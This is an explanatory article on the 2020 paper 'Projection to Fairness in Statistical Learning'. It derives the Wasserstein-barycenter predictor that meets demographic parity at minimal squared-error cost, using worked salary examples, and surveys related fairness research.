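# "Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning" by Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020)

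## The problem of fair regression and the tools the paper uses

*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) is a mathematical statistics paper by Thibaut Le Gouic and Philippe Rigollet of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jean-Michel Loubes of the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse. It considers a model that predicts a number, such as a salary, for people who belong to different groups, such as men and women. The paper shows how to change the predictions as little as possible so that every group has the same distribution of predictions, and how much accuracy must be lost. It uses optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The closest fair predictor gives each person a weighted average of the predictions found at that person's rank in each group. The unavoidable loss of accuracy equals the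 average squared distance, as defined in optimal transport, between the groups' original distributions and a common one. The paper contains theorems and an algorithm but no experiments.

### Predicting a number for two groups

Suppose a lender wants to predict applicants' salaries. Write $Y$ for the true salary, $X$ for features such as education, occupation and weekly hours, and $S$ for the sensitive attribute, the group label that should not influence the prediction. Here $S$ takes two values, A and B, and group $s$ makes up a share $\pi_s$ of the population. A predictor of a number, or regressor, is a function $g(x,s)$. Le Gouic and colleagues judge it by its squared-error risk,

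$$R(g) = E\big[(Y - g(X,S))^2\big],$$

so that an error of 10,000 euros counts four times as much as an error of 5,000.

The regressor with the lowest risk is the Bayes regressor, $\eta_s(x) = E[Y \mid X = x, S = s]$. For the lender, $\eta_A(x)$ is the mean salary of group A members with features $x$. It is the best guess because the mean of a set of numbers is the constant with the smallest average squared distance to them. In practice a statistician estimates the Bayes regressor from data, but the theory starts by treating it as known.

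The distributions of the Bayes regressor's predictions in the two groups, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, can differ for two reasons. Members of group A may more often work part-time or in low-paid occupations, which is a difference in $X$. Employers may also have paid group A less for the same work, in which case $\eta_A(x)$ is lower than $\eta_B(x)$ at the same $x$.

### Demographic parity

A regressor satisfies demographic parity if its prediction is independent of $S$, meaning that for every number $t$, the probability $P(g(X,S) \le t \mid S = s)$ is the same in every group. For example, groups A and B would have the same share of predicted salaries below 30,000 euros, the same share below 50,000, and so on.

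For a yes-or-no decision the condition becomes much simpler. A prediction that can only be 0 or 1 has a distribution with one free number, the probability of a 1, so demographic parity reduces to equal acceptance rates:

$$P(g(X,S) = 1 \mid S = A) = P(g(X,S) = 1 \mid S = B).$$

If the numerical condition holds, so does the yes-or-no condition at any cutoff the lender later chooses. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) gave this as a reason for working with full distributions of scores in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. Equal averages would not guarantee it. If the predictions are 40, 40 and 40 thousand in group A and 20, 40 and 60 thousand in group B, the averages are equal, but a lender who requires 50 thousand accepts a third of group B and nobody from group A.

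US regulators have used a looser standard for yes-or-no decisions, based on the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's acceptance rate divided by the other's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), uses the minority's rate as the numerator and adopts the 80 percent rule advocated by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a ratio of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. If 35% of group A and 50% of group B clear the lender's cutoff, the ratio is 0.7. Demographic parity requires a ratio of exactly 1. A low ratio is not illegal in itself, since an employer can plead business necessity.

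Demographic parity is a demanding condition, and there are other definitions of fairness. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a college where women apply more often to departments with low admission rates. One might think it fair that this choice lowers women's overall admission rate, and unfair only if the college treats women and men differently within the same department. Demographic parity removes both effects. Another criterion, equality of odds, requires predictions to be independent of $S$ only among people with the same true outcome. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) describes it as especially well suited to cases where the ground truth behind past decisions is available. It offers less protection if the recorded outcomes themselves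 result from discrimination.

### Why hiding the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting $S$ from the inputs does not solve the problem, because other features carry much of the same information. If group A works part-time more often, a model that uses weekly hours will still predict lower salaries for A. Loubes (2018) made this point in the conference slides *Fairness in Machine Learning*, alongside a standard income data set whose features include marital status, occupation and hours per week.

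Courts have faced the same problem in cases that involved no algorithm. Feldman and colleagues recount *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the company selected workers by intelligence test scores and high-school diplomas. Both correlated with race, and the US Supreme Court ruled the practice illegal even though race was not an explicit criterion.

There is a precise version of this argument. Try to guess $S$ from $X$ alone, and measure the guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. A coin flip scores one half. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved that the lowest achievable rate is

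$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - d_{TV}\big),$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the distributions of $X$ in the two groups fail to overlap. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Only when it is 0, so that nobody can guess $S$ better than by tossing a coin, does every predictor built on $X$ alone satisfy demographic parity. Real salary data will rarely meet that condition.

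Engineers can alter the data so that the features no longer reveal the group, constrain or penalise the model during training, or adjust the model's outputs, which is called post-processing. Altered data can be reused to train other models. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues remark that changing how the model is built may be too intrusive for many companies. Le Gouic and colleagues chose post-processing, which requires no retraining. Their fair predictor takes $S$ as an input because the right adjustment depends on the group. For example, a predicted salary of 50,000 may be at the top of group A and in the middle of group B.

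### Comparing distributions rank by rank

Bringing two distributions together with the least change requires a measure of how far apart they are. Let $F_s(t)$ be the share of group $s$ with a prediction of at most $t$. The quantile function $F_s^{-1}(u)$ gives the smallest value $t$ at which $F_s(t)$ is at least $u$. For example, $F_A^{-1}(0.5)$ is the median prediction in group A, and $F_A^{-1}(0.9)$ is the value that 90% of the group's predictions do not exceed.

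Optimal transport goes back to a memoir of 1781 in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. In the modern version the pile and the ditch are probability distributions, and a plan for moving one onto the other is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs values of the first with values of the second. The squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared gap that any coupling can achieve. On the real line the best coupling has a simple form, which Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, derive in their textbook: pair values of equal rank. This gives

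$$W_2^2(\mu_A, \mu_B) = \int_0^1 \big(F_A^{-1}(u) - F_B^{-1}(u)\big)^2\, du.$$

Three predictions per group, in thousands of euros, are enough to see it at work. The last column gives the midpoint at each rank.

| Rank | Group A | Group B | Gap | Squared gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 32 | 2 | 4 | 31 |
| Middle | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 45 |
| Highest | 50 | 64 | 14 | 196 | 57 |

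The squared gaps average 100, so $W_2$ is 10, or 10,000 euros. If the two lower pairs cross instead, with 30 matched to 50 and 40 matched to 32, the squared gaps are 400, 64 and 196, and their average rises to 220. Crossing two pairs never lowers the average, because for $a \le a'$ and $b \le b'$ it adds $2(a'-a)(b'-b) \ge 0$ to the sum of squares. We can therefore uncross any pairing that breaks the order of ranks, one crossing at a time, without raising the sum.

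The distance is zero only when the two quantile functions agree at almost every rank, which means the distributions are the same. So for two groups, demographic parity holds exactly when the $W_2$ distance between the distributions of their predictions is zero. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses this fact to measure discrimination in insurance models.

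### The barycenter as an average of distributions

Parity requires one common distribution for all groups, and many distributions could serve. The natural candidate is an average, but it is less obvious what an average of distributions should be. Chewi and colleagues start from a property of ordinary averages: the mean of several points is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Replace the points by distributions and the ordinary distance by $W_2$, and the result is the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution $\nu$ that minimises

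$$\sum_s \pi_s W_2^2(\mu_s, \nu).$$

In many dimensions this is hard to compute. On the real line the formula for $W_2$ splits the problem into a separate one for each rank $u$, namely to find the number closest, in weighted squared distance, to the groups' values $F_s^{-1}(u)$. The answer is their weighted mean. As these means rise with $u$, they form a valid quantile function, and so

$$F_{\bar\nu}^{-1}(u) = \sum_s \pi_s F_s^{-1}(u),$$

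where $\bar\nu$ is the barycenter. With groups of equal size, the barycenter in the example consists of the midpoints 31, 45 and 57. If group A makes up three quarters of the population, its values move towards A's, to 30.5, 42.5 and 53.5.

Pooling the groups would instead put all six predictions into one list, 30, 32, 40, 50, 50 and 64, and use the distribution of that list as the common target. This would also give parity if both groups followed it, but with equal groups the weighted sum of squared distances is 50 for the pooled distribution and 25 for the barycenter. Under pooling, someone in group A with a prediction of 40 would keep it or move to 50 with equal probability, whereas the barycenter moves everyone at that rank to 45. If A's predictions instead clustered near 30 and B's near 60, the pooled distribution would have two peaks with almost nobody between them, while the barycenter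 would have a single peak near 45.

The barycenter is still the standard target in this line of research. For example, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) builds its optimal predictor from barycenters of the Bayes predictor's group distributions.

### Optimal transport in fairness research before the paper

Researchers first applied these tools to input data. Feldman and colleagues had proposed transforming the features so that nobody could predict the group from them. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, a team that included Paula Gordaliza and Loubes, extended that kind of repair to several features at once in work they published at a machine-learning conference in 2019. They moved each group's features to the barycenter of the two feature distributions, after which any classifier trained on the repaired data has equal acceptance rates. They also asked how much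 the repair could harm a classifier. Suppose that the probability of a positive outcome changes by at most $K$ times the change in the features. The best classifier on the repaired data then makes at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,K\Big(\sum_s \pi_s W_2^2(\mu_s, \nu)\Big)^{1/2}$$

more errors, as a share of all cases, than the best classifier on the original data. In this formula $\mu_s$ is the distribution of group $s$'s features and $\nu$ is the common target. The barycenter makes the bound as small as possible, which is a reason to choose it. But an upper bound leaves open how large the loss really is, and a different target might do less harm. The authors themselves offered the result only as a guideline.

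Jiang and colleagues moved the scores of a classifier instead. A score between 0 and 1 becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold, and moving a person's score from $x$ to $T(x)$ changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the two. If every threshold is equally likely, the probability of a change is $|x - T(x)|$. The expected share of changed decisions is therefore the average of $|x - T(x)|$, and minimising it leads to the 1-Wasserstein distance, which uses absolute gaps where $W_2$ uses squared ones. The best common target is the barycenter for that distance, which is built from weighted medians, while the $W_2$ barycenter uses weighted means. As a result, with two groups of unequal size, only the smaller group's scores move.

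*Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) showed that moving each group to the weighted $W_2$ barycenter minimises the average squared change in the values. In February 2020, Chiappa and colleagues used the same target distribution for regression, by asking which common distribution keeps the outputs closest to those of the unfair model. Predictions can stay close to that model's outputs and still be inaccurate for $Y$, since the model itself may be poor. These results therefore did not establish the exact minimum increase in mean squared error over the Bayes regressor that demographic parity forces.

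## The closest fair predictor and its exact cost

Demographic parity reduces accuracy whenever the Bayes regressor's predictions are distributed differently across groups, and Le Gouic and colleagues found exactly by how much. *Computing the price for fairness in a regression framework* (Le Gouic and Loubes, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, already contained the main argument. It turns the problem of minimizing squared error into one about distances between distributions, whose solution is the barycenter.

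### The proof

Take any predictor $g$. Its error $Y - g$ is the sum of $Y - \eta$ and $\eta - g$. Among people with the same features and group, $Y - \eta$ averages zero, because $\eta$ is their mean outcome, while $\eta - g$ is constant. The cross term in the square therefore vanishes, as in Pythagoras' theorem, and

$$R(g) = R(\eta) + E\big[(g-\eta)^2\big].$$

Suppose half the people with certain features earn 40 thousand euros and half earn 60 thousand. The best prediction for them is 50, with a mean squared error of 100. A prediction of 53 is off by 13 for one half and 7 for the other, so its mean squared error is 109, which is 100 plus the squared distance $3^2$ between 53 and 50. In general, the excess risk of a predictor, its risk minus that of the Bayes regressor $\eta$, is its mean squared distance from $\eta$. The most accurate fair predictor is therefore the fair predictor closest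 to $\eta$.

Within group $s$, each person has two numbers, $\eta$ and $g$. Together they pair the distribution $\mu_s$ with $\nu_s$, the distribution of $g$'s predictions in that group. This pairing is a coupling, so its mean squared gap is at least $W_2^2$:

$$E\big[(g-\eta)^2 \mid S=s\big] \ge W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu_s).$$

A predictor can do worse than this bound, for instance by giving its highest values to the people with the lowest $\eta$. To attain the bound, it must keep people in the same order as $\eta$ within each group. If $\mu_s$ has a density, ties have probability zero and the ranks $F_s(\eta_s(x))$ are uniform on $[0,1]$. Assigning each person the value at the same rank in $\nu_s$ then gives predictions with distribution $\nu_s$. Because this pairs equal ranks, the mean squared distance between the new predictions and $\eta$ equals $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu_s)$.

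Averaging over groups gives Theorem 3. For a broad family $\mathcal G$ of fair predictors, and group prediction distributions with densities, the smallest excess risk is

$$\mathcal E(\mathcal G) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal G} \sum_s \pi_s W_2^2\big(\mu_s, \nu_s(g)\big).$$

Under demographic parity all the $\nu_s$ are one distribution $\nu$. The distribution that minimises the sum is then, by definition, the Wasserstein barycenter $\bar\nu$. Theorem 6 gives the predictor that attains it:

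$$g^*(x,s) = \sum_t \pi_t F_t^{-1}\big(F_s(\eta_s(x))\big), \qquad \text{cost of fairness} = \sum_s \pi_s W_2^2(\mu_s,\bar\nu).$$

This is the weighted average of the groups' predictions at the person's rank. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, independently derived the same formula and interpreted it as a rule that two candidates with the same rank in their own groups should receive the same salary.

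With two groups the cost has a shorter form. At each rank the barycenter lies a fraction $\pi_B$ of the way from A's value to B's, so A's squared distance to it is $\pi_B^2 W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B)$ and B's is $\pi_A^2 W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B)$. Weighting by population share gives

$$\pi_A\pi_B^2\, W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B) + \pi_B\pi_A^2\, W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B) = \pi_A\pi_B\, W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B).$$

### An example with normal distributions

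Let group A be a quarter of the population, with predicted salaries that follow a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 4, in thousands of euros. Group B is the other three quarters, with mean 40 and standard deviation 8. The value at a given rank in a normal distribution is the mean plus $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ depends only on the rank. Averaging at each rank therefore averages the means and the standard deviations separately. The barycenter is normal with mean $0.25 \times 30 + 0.75 \times 40 = 37.5$ and standard deviation $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 8 = 7$.

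The squared distance between the groups is $(40-30)^2 + (8-4)^2 = 116$, so the cost is $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 116 = 21.75$. Of this, 18.75 comes from the difference in means and 3 from the difference in spread. Other fair predictors cost more:

| Common distribution for both groups | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Barycenter, mean 37.5 and standard deviation 7 | 21.75 |
| Group B's distribution | 29 |
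| The same prediction, 37.5, for everyone | 70.75 |
| Group A's distribution | 87 |

A member of A with a prediction of 34 and a member of B with a prediction of 48 are both one standard deviation above their group's mean. They have the same rank within their groups, so both receive $37.5 + 7 = 44.5$. The member of A gains 10.5 and the member of B loses 3.5. Chzhen and colleagues point out that this kind of correction can raise the total pay of such a pair, here by 7. But B has three members at that rank for each member of A, and their three losses of 3.5 cancel the gain of 10.5. The correction never changes the average prediction over the whole population.

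The smaller group's predictions move further, three times as far in this case, because the barycenter lies closer to the larger group. The correction raises most predictions in A, the lower-paid group, but lowers about 0.6% of them. A's predictions are less spread out than B's, so those more than 2.5 standard deviations below A's mean are higher than B's at the same rank.

### Why "projection" needs this proof

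In geometry, the projection of a point onto a set is the closest point in that set. By a standard theorem, exactly one such point exists if the set is closed and convex. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members. The set of predictors that satisfy demographic parity is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it.

De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues (2024), in *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints*, give a counterexample with two people in each group. In salaries, it could look like this:

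| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Second predictor | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Their average | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Both predictors are fair, since each gives one 40 and one 60 to each group. Their average gives a 50 to everyone in B and to nobody in A, so it is unfair. De Lara and colleagues proved that the set of fair predictors is non-convex whenever the two groups' inputs have different distributions with densities. A convex penalty that is zero for two predictors is also zero for their average, so no convex penalty can be zero exactly on the fair predictors. Engineers who add a parity penalty during training therefore lose the usual assurance that an optimiser will find the best solution.

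The set of fair predictors is not convex, so the general theorem does not apply. Le Gouic and colleagues avoid this difficulty by working with distributions, which on the real line can be described by their quantile functions. The average of two quantile functions is again a quantile function, so the set of candidate distributions is convex in this description, and $W_2$ is the ordinary root-mean-square distance. The closest common distribution is therefore unique, and when the distributions have densities, there is only one way to assign its values to people that respects their ranks. So the projection exists and is unique.

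### Profile-complete classes

Theorem 3 covers more than demographic parity. A predictor's profile is the list of its distributions, one for each group. A class of predictors is profile-complete if, whenever it contains a predictor, it also contains every other predictor with the same profile. The proof needs this property because it replaces $g$ with a predictor that has the same profile but better-ordered ranks, and the replacement must still count as fair.

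Demographic parity is one such condition, and Le Gouic and Loubes give two looser ones. The first bounds the variance of the groups' average predictions, $\mathrm{Var}(E[g(X,S) \mid S]) \le \alpha$. In the salary example this variance is 18.75 before any correction. Setting $\alpha$ to zero forces the averages to be equal. The smallest correction that achieves this shifts each group's predictions by a constant, with a mean squared change of 18.75. Demographic parity also requires equal spreads, which adds the remaining 3. The second condition applies to yes-or-no decisions and limits the disparate impact ratio, which depends only on the groups' acceptance rates.

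Equality of odds is not profile-complete, because it depends on which people a predictor gets wrong, and two predictors with identical distributions in each group can make their mistakes on different people. The class of predictors that cannot use $S$ is not profile-complete either, because the replacement treats people with the same features differently depending on their group. For such classes, the right-hand side of Theorem 3 is still a lower bound on the loss, but the true loss may be higher.

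### Ties and yes-or-no decisions

The formula for $g^*$ can fail if many people share the same prediction, because a rule that treats them all alike cannot spread them over several values. Suppose group A contains two equally common types of people, with predictions of 30 and 50, and group B contains three, with predictions of 36, 48 and 60. The groups are equally large. A deterministic predictor can split A only into halves and B only into thirds, so it can give both groups the same distribution only by giving everyone the same number. De Lara and colleagues proved this for any two group sizes without a common divisor. The best constant, 44, raises the mean squared error by 114.

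Le Gouic and Loubes remove the obstacle by letting the predictor draw at random among the values that the best coupling assigns to a tied prediction. In the example, the members of A with a prediction of 30 occupy the lower half of the ranks. Two thirds of those ranks match B's 36 and one third match B's 48, so each of these members receives 33 with probability 2/3 and 39 with probability 1/3. The cost falls from 114 to 25, but two people with the same features and group can now receive different predictions. No draw is necessary when the predictions have densities, which is why *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* also assumes continuous prediction distributions.

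Classification raises a different problem, which the paper treats in Remark 5. If $Y$ and $g$ can only be 0 or 1, the squared error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so $R(g)$ is the error rate. Theorem 3 still applies, but it compares $g$ with $\eta$, which is now a probability that no classifier can output. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.7 for everyone. The best classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong 30% of the time, while the mean squared error of $\eta$ is 0.21. By the theorem, this classifier has a loss of 0.09, even though it is already both optimal and fair. The loss comes from rounding 0.7 up to 1. For classifiers, the theorem therefore does not measure the loss due to fairness, but it remains informative about scores before anyone applies a threshold.

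### Projecting a predictor other than the Bayes regressor

Nobody has the exact Bayes regressor $\eta$, but a company can apply the same formula to its trained model $h$, using the distributions of $h$'s predictions in each group. Only the Pythagorean step required $\eta$ to be the conditional mean; the other steps work for any predictor. The result, $g_h$, is the fair predictor closest to $h$, but not necessarily the most accurate fair predictor, which comes from projecting $\eta$.

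The difference has a simple bound. Write $\|f\|$ for the root mean square of $f$, and $C$ for the cost of fairness, so that $\|g^* - \eta\| = \sqrt C$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|g_h - \eta\| \le \|g_h - h\| + \|h - \eta\|.$$

Since $g_h$ is the closest fair predictor to $h$, and $g^*$ is also fair, $\|g_h - h\|$ is at most $\|g^* - h\|$, which is at most $\sqrt C + \|\eta - h\|$. Therefore

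$$\sqrt{R(g_h) - R(\eta)} \le \sqrt C + 2\|h-\eta\|.$$

In the salary example, $\sqrt C$ is about 4.7. If $h$ differs from $\eta$ by a root mean square of 1, the projection of $h$ has a root excess risk of at most about 6.7.

The damage an error does depends on whether it changes the ranks. Suppose $h$ overestimates everyone in A by 5. The ranks stay the same, the projection is 1.25 too high for everyone, and the excess risk rises only from 21.75 to about 23.3. Now suppose $h$ has the correct distribution in each group but reverses the order within A, so that the best-paid people in A get the lowest predictions. Its projection is fair and has an excess risk of 49.75, but the mean squared distance between $h$ and its projection is still 21.75. A company that computes the formula from its own model's outputs learns how far the correction moves the predictions, but it learns the loss of accuracy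 only if the model is close to $\eta$.

### Accuracy on biased data

The risk $R(g)$ compares predictions with $Y$, the outcome in the data. Le Gouic and Loubes point out that fairness therefore lowers accuracy on data that share the biases of the training data. This caveat is only implicit in the final version, but it matters for interpreting 21.75.

Recorded outcomes are often a poor stand-in for what people want to predict. Chzhen and colleagues remark that the market salary in their example might itself be discriminatory. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites an analysis of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The analysis used re-arrest within two years as the ground truth. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the example of redlining, in which US lenders denied loans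 to qualified Black applicants. A model that reproduces those decisions would score as accurate. On this view, a drop in accuracy measured against biased labels may not be a real loss, and *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false for that reason.

In the salary example, suppose that without discrimination both groups' expected salaries would follow B's distribution, and that discrimination lowered A's distribution to the observed one without changing anyone's rank. The table gives each predictor's excess risk against the recorded salaries and against the salaries people would have earned without discrimination.

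| Predictor | Recorded salaries | Salaries without discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes regressor | 0 | 29 |
| Projection to fairness | 21.75 | 7.25 |
| Group B's distribution for everyone | 29 | 0 |

Under this assumption, the projection improves accuracy by exactly as much as it appears to harm it. It is also no longer the best fair predictor, because the barycenter gives A's depressed salaries a weight of one quarter. If A's salaries are instead lower only because its members work fewer hours, the loss of 21.75 is real. The data would be the same in both cases, so no calculation from the data, including the one in Theorem 6, can show which is true.

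Work on classification supports the objection under particular assumptions. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied the equal opportunity constraint, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people whose true label is positive. They proved that training under this constraint recovers the best classifier for the true data under several models of how the training data became biased. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, showed that for any fair classifier with suboptimal accuracy on the given data, there are ideal distributions on which it is both fair and optimal. But the existence of such distributions is no evidence that an unbiased world would match them.

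A direct test needs data with two sets of labels. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 school students for whom people had guessed the outcomes. They trained models on the guesses, which they took to be the more biased labels. As they made the models fairer, accuracy fell against further guesses but rose against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is one small data set with yes-or-no outcomes, and they did not project a numerical predictor to the barycenter.

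The theorem has two good defences. First, demographic parity does not refer to $Y$, so biased labels cannot make a fair predictor unfair. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) makes this point for classifiers: if errors in the labels leave the features unchanged, decision thresholds that equalise acceptance rates on the biased data also equalise them on the unbiased data. Second, for some users the recorded outcome is the one that matters. A lender's borrowers repay out of the salaries they actually receive, however unfair, so the lender bears the full loss. But the theorem gives no reason to treat the recorded salary as the right target.

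## How the result relates to other barycenter-based work

Two teams found the formula for $g^*$ within weeks of each other. Later papers relaxed its main conditions. Some let the groups differ by a limited amount, some compare only people who are alike in a chosen respect, and some predict without the sensitive attribute. The theorems discussed here assume the relevant distributions are known.

### Two papers, one formula

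Le Gouic and Loubes posted the first two versions of their paper on 24 and 26 May 2020, under titles about the "price for fairness in a regression framework". In those versions the outcome could be a vector, such as a salary together with a bonus. The third version, of 17 June, added Rigollet as an author, took the present title and restricted the outcome to a single number. Chzhen and colleagues posted the same formula, also in June. They wrote that they learned of the other result only after completing their own. They described the other result as independent and as covering vectors, which matches the May versions.

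Vectors are harder because they have no natural ranks and because parity must hold for the components jointly. Suppose that in each group, predicted salary is 40 for half the people and 60 for the other half, and predicted bonus is 2 for half and 6 for the other half. If high salaries come with high bonuses in group A but with low bonuses in group B, each component satisfies parity on its own, but predicted total pay is 42 or 66 in A and 46 or 62 in B.

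Le Gouic and colleagues describe the barycenter without using ranks. They pick one prediction from each group so that the picked values are, on average, as close as possible to their weighted mean. The barycenter is the distribution of that mean. For single numbers, the best method is to pick predictions of equal rank, which gives $g^*$. The same problem can be posed for vectors, but it generally has no explicit solution.

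Chzhen and colleagues treat only demographic parity, whereas Theorem 3 of Le Gouic and colleagues covers every profile-complete class. Chzhen and colleagues went further on estimation, giving finite-sample guarantees. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, credit the theorem to both papers.

Both teams measured accuracy by squared error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, extended the approach to other losses. These include cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes, pinball loss for predicting quantiles, and Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme outcomes. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, set out conditions under which ranks still solve the problem. A single score must contain everything that the features and the group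 reveal about the outcome, and matching higher scores with higher predictions must be the cheapest pairing. The best common prediction at rank $u$ is then the number $q$ that minimises

$$\sum_s \pi_s\, L\big(F_s^{-1}(u), q\big),$$

where $L(z,q)$ is the expected loss from predicting $q$ for someone with score $z$. In other words, it is the best single prediction for everyone at that rank. Under squared error that is their mean outcome, and under absolute error their median outcome. Cross-entropy leads to the mean again. If people at some rank have a probability of 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in the other, and the groups are equally large, the best common prediction is 0.4 under both squared error and cross-entropy.

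### Allowing part of the gap

Exact parity may cost more accuracy than a company will accept. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore asked what happens if some unfairness may remain. They measure the unfairness of a predictor $f$ by the weighted squared distance from its group distributions to their own barycenter:

$$U(f) = \min_\nu \sum_s \pi_s W_2^2\big(\nu_s(f), \nu\big).$$

For the Bayes regressor this equals the cost of fairness, $C$. They then looked for the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most $\alpha C$, for a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and found that it is a mixture of the two predictors already known:

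$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\eta + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,g^*, \qquad \text{cost} = (1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\, C.$$

The mixture moves each person's prediction a fraction $1-\sqrt\alpha$ of the way to $g^*$, the barycenter's value at their rank, and this shift determines the loss in accuracy. The remaining distance is $\sqrt\alpha$ times the original, so the unfairness falls to $\alpha C$.

No other predictor $f$ with unfairness at most $\alpha C$ does better. In root-mean-square distance, moving $f$'s group distributions to their barycenter covers at most $\sqrt{\alpha C}$. Moving from $\eta$ to $f$ and then to that barycenter gives all groups the same distribution, which by Theorem 6 requires a total distance of at least $\sqrt C$. The distance from $\eta$ to $f$ is therefore at least $\sqrt C - \sqrt{\alpha C}$, and squaring this gives $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2 C$, the value above.

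In the example with normal distributions, where $C = 21.75$, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share of unfairness left, $\alpha$ | Gap between average predictions | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 7.1 | 1.87 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 5.44 |
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 10.17 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 17.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 21.75 |

Chzhen and Schreuder stress how much accuracy a mild relaxation of the fairness constraint saves. In the salary example, removing the first half of the unfairness raises the error by 1.87, while removing the last hundredth raises it by 4.13. But $U$ is a squared quantity, so halving it still leaves 71% of the gap in salaries. Halving the gap itself raises the error by a quarter of $C$.

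The remaining gap can greatly affect decisions. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a predicted salary of at least 45,000 euros. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the lender accepts about 0.4% of group A and 23% of group B, far short of the 80 percent rule. Under exact parity, it accepts 14% of each group. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that, for predictions with bounded densities, a small $U$ limits the differences in acceptance rates at every cutoff. But their bound grows with the fourth root of $U$, which falls by only 16% when $U$ is halved.

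They also point out that the weights in the barycenter need not be the population shares. Population shares minimise the mean squared error over the whole population. With equal weights, the common distribution in the example has mean 35 and standard deviation 6, so both groups move equally far and the error rises by 29. If the weights are inversely proportional to group size, the larger group moves farther and the error rises by 50.75.

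In October 2026 Wang and colleagues studied a different form of partial parity, a direct cap $\varepsilon$ on the distance between any two groups. With two groups, the squared error at each rank is the sum of a term that depends on the weighted average of the groups' values and a term that depends on the gap between them. Changing the average adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best solution keeps the average and changes only the gap. How the gap changes depends on which distance is capped.

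The groups from the first example, with predictions of 30, 40 and 50 in A and 32, 50 and 64 in B, illustrate the three rules. Each cap is half the original value of the distance it limits.

| Constraint | Gap at lowest, middle and highest rank | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 10, 14 | 0 |
| Average gap at most 4.33 ($W_1$) | 0, 4.5, 8.5 | 5.38 |
| Root-mean-square gap at most 5 ($W_2$) | 1, 5, 7 | 6.25 |
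| Largest gap at most 7 ($W_\infty$) | 2, 7, 7 | 4.83 |
| Exact parity | 0, 0, 0 | 25 |

The $W_1$ cap subtracts the same amount, here 5.5, from every gap larger than that amount and sets the rest to zero, which is called soft-thresholding. The $W_2$ cap shrinks all gaps by the same factor. The $W_\infty$ cap clips large gaps and leaves the others unchanged. We can't use the costs to rank the rules, because each row satisfies a different constraint.

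The $W_2$ rule agrees with the $\alpha$ formula. If the original distance between the groups is $D$, the cap multiplies every gap by $\varepsilon/D$, while the $\alpha$ formula multiplies it by $\sqrt\alpha$. Setting $\sqrt\alpha = \varepsilon/D$ gives the same predictor, with cost

$$\pi_A\pi_B (D-\varepsilon)^2 = (1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\, \pi_A\pi_B D^2 = (1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\, C.$$

With three or more groups, the two approaches can differ. Take three equally large groups whose distributions have the same shape and averages of 30, 48 and 50. A cap of 10 on every pairwise distance moves the averages to 36, 46 and 46. The $\alpha$ formula with the same largest gap gives 36.3, 45.3 and 46.3. Its mean squared change in the predictions is slightly larger because it also preserves half of the 2-point gap between the second and third groups.

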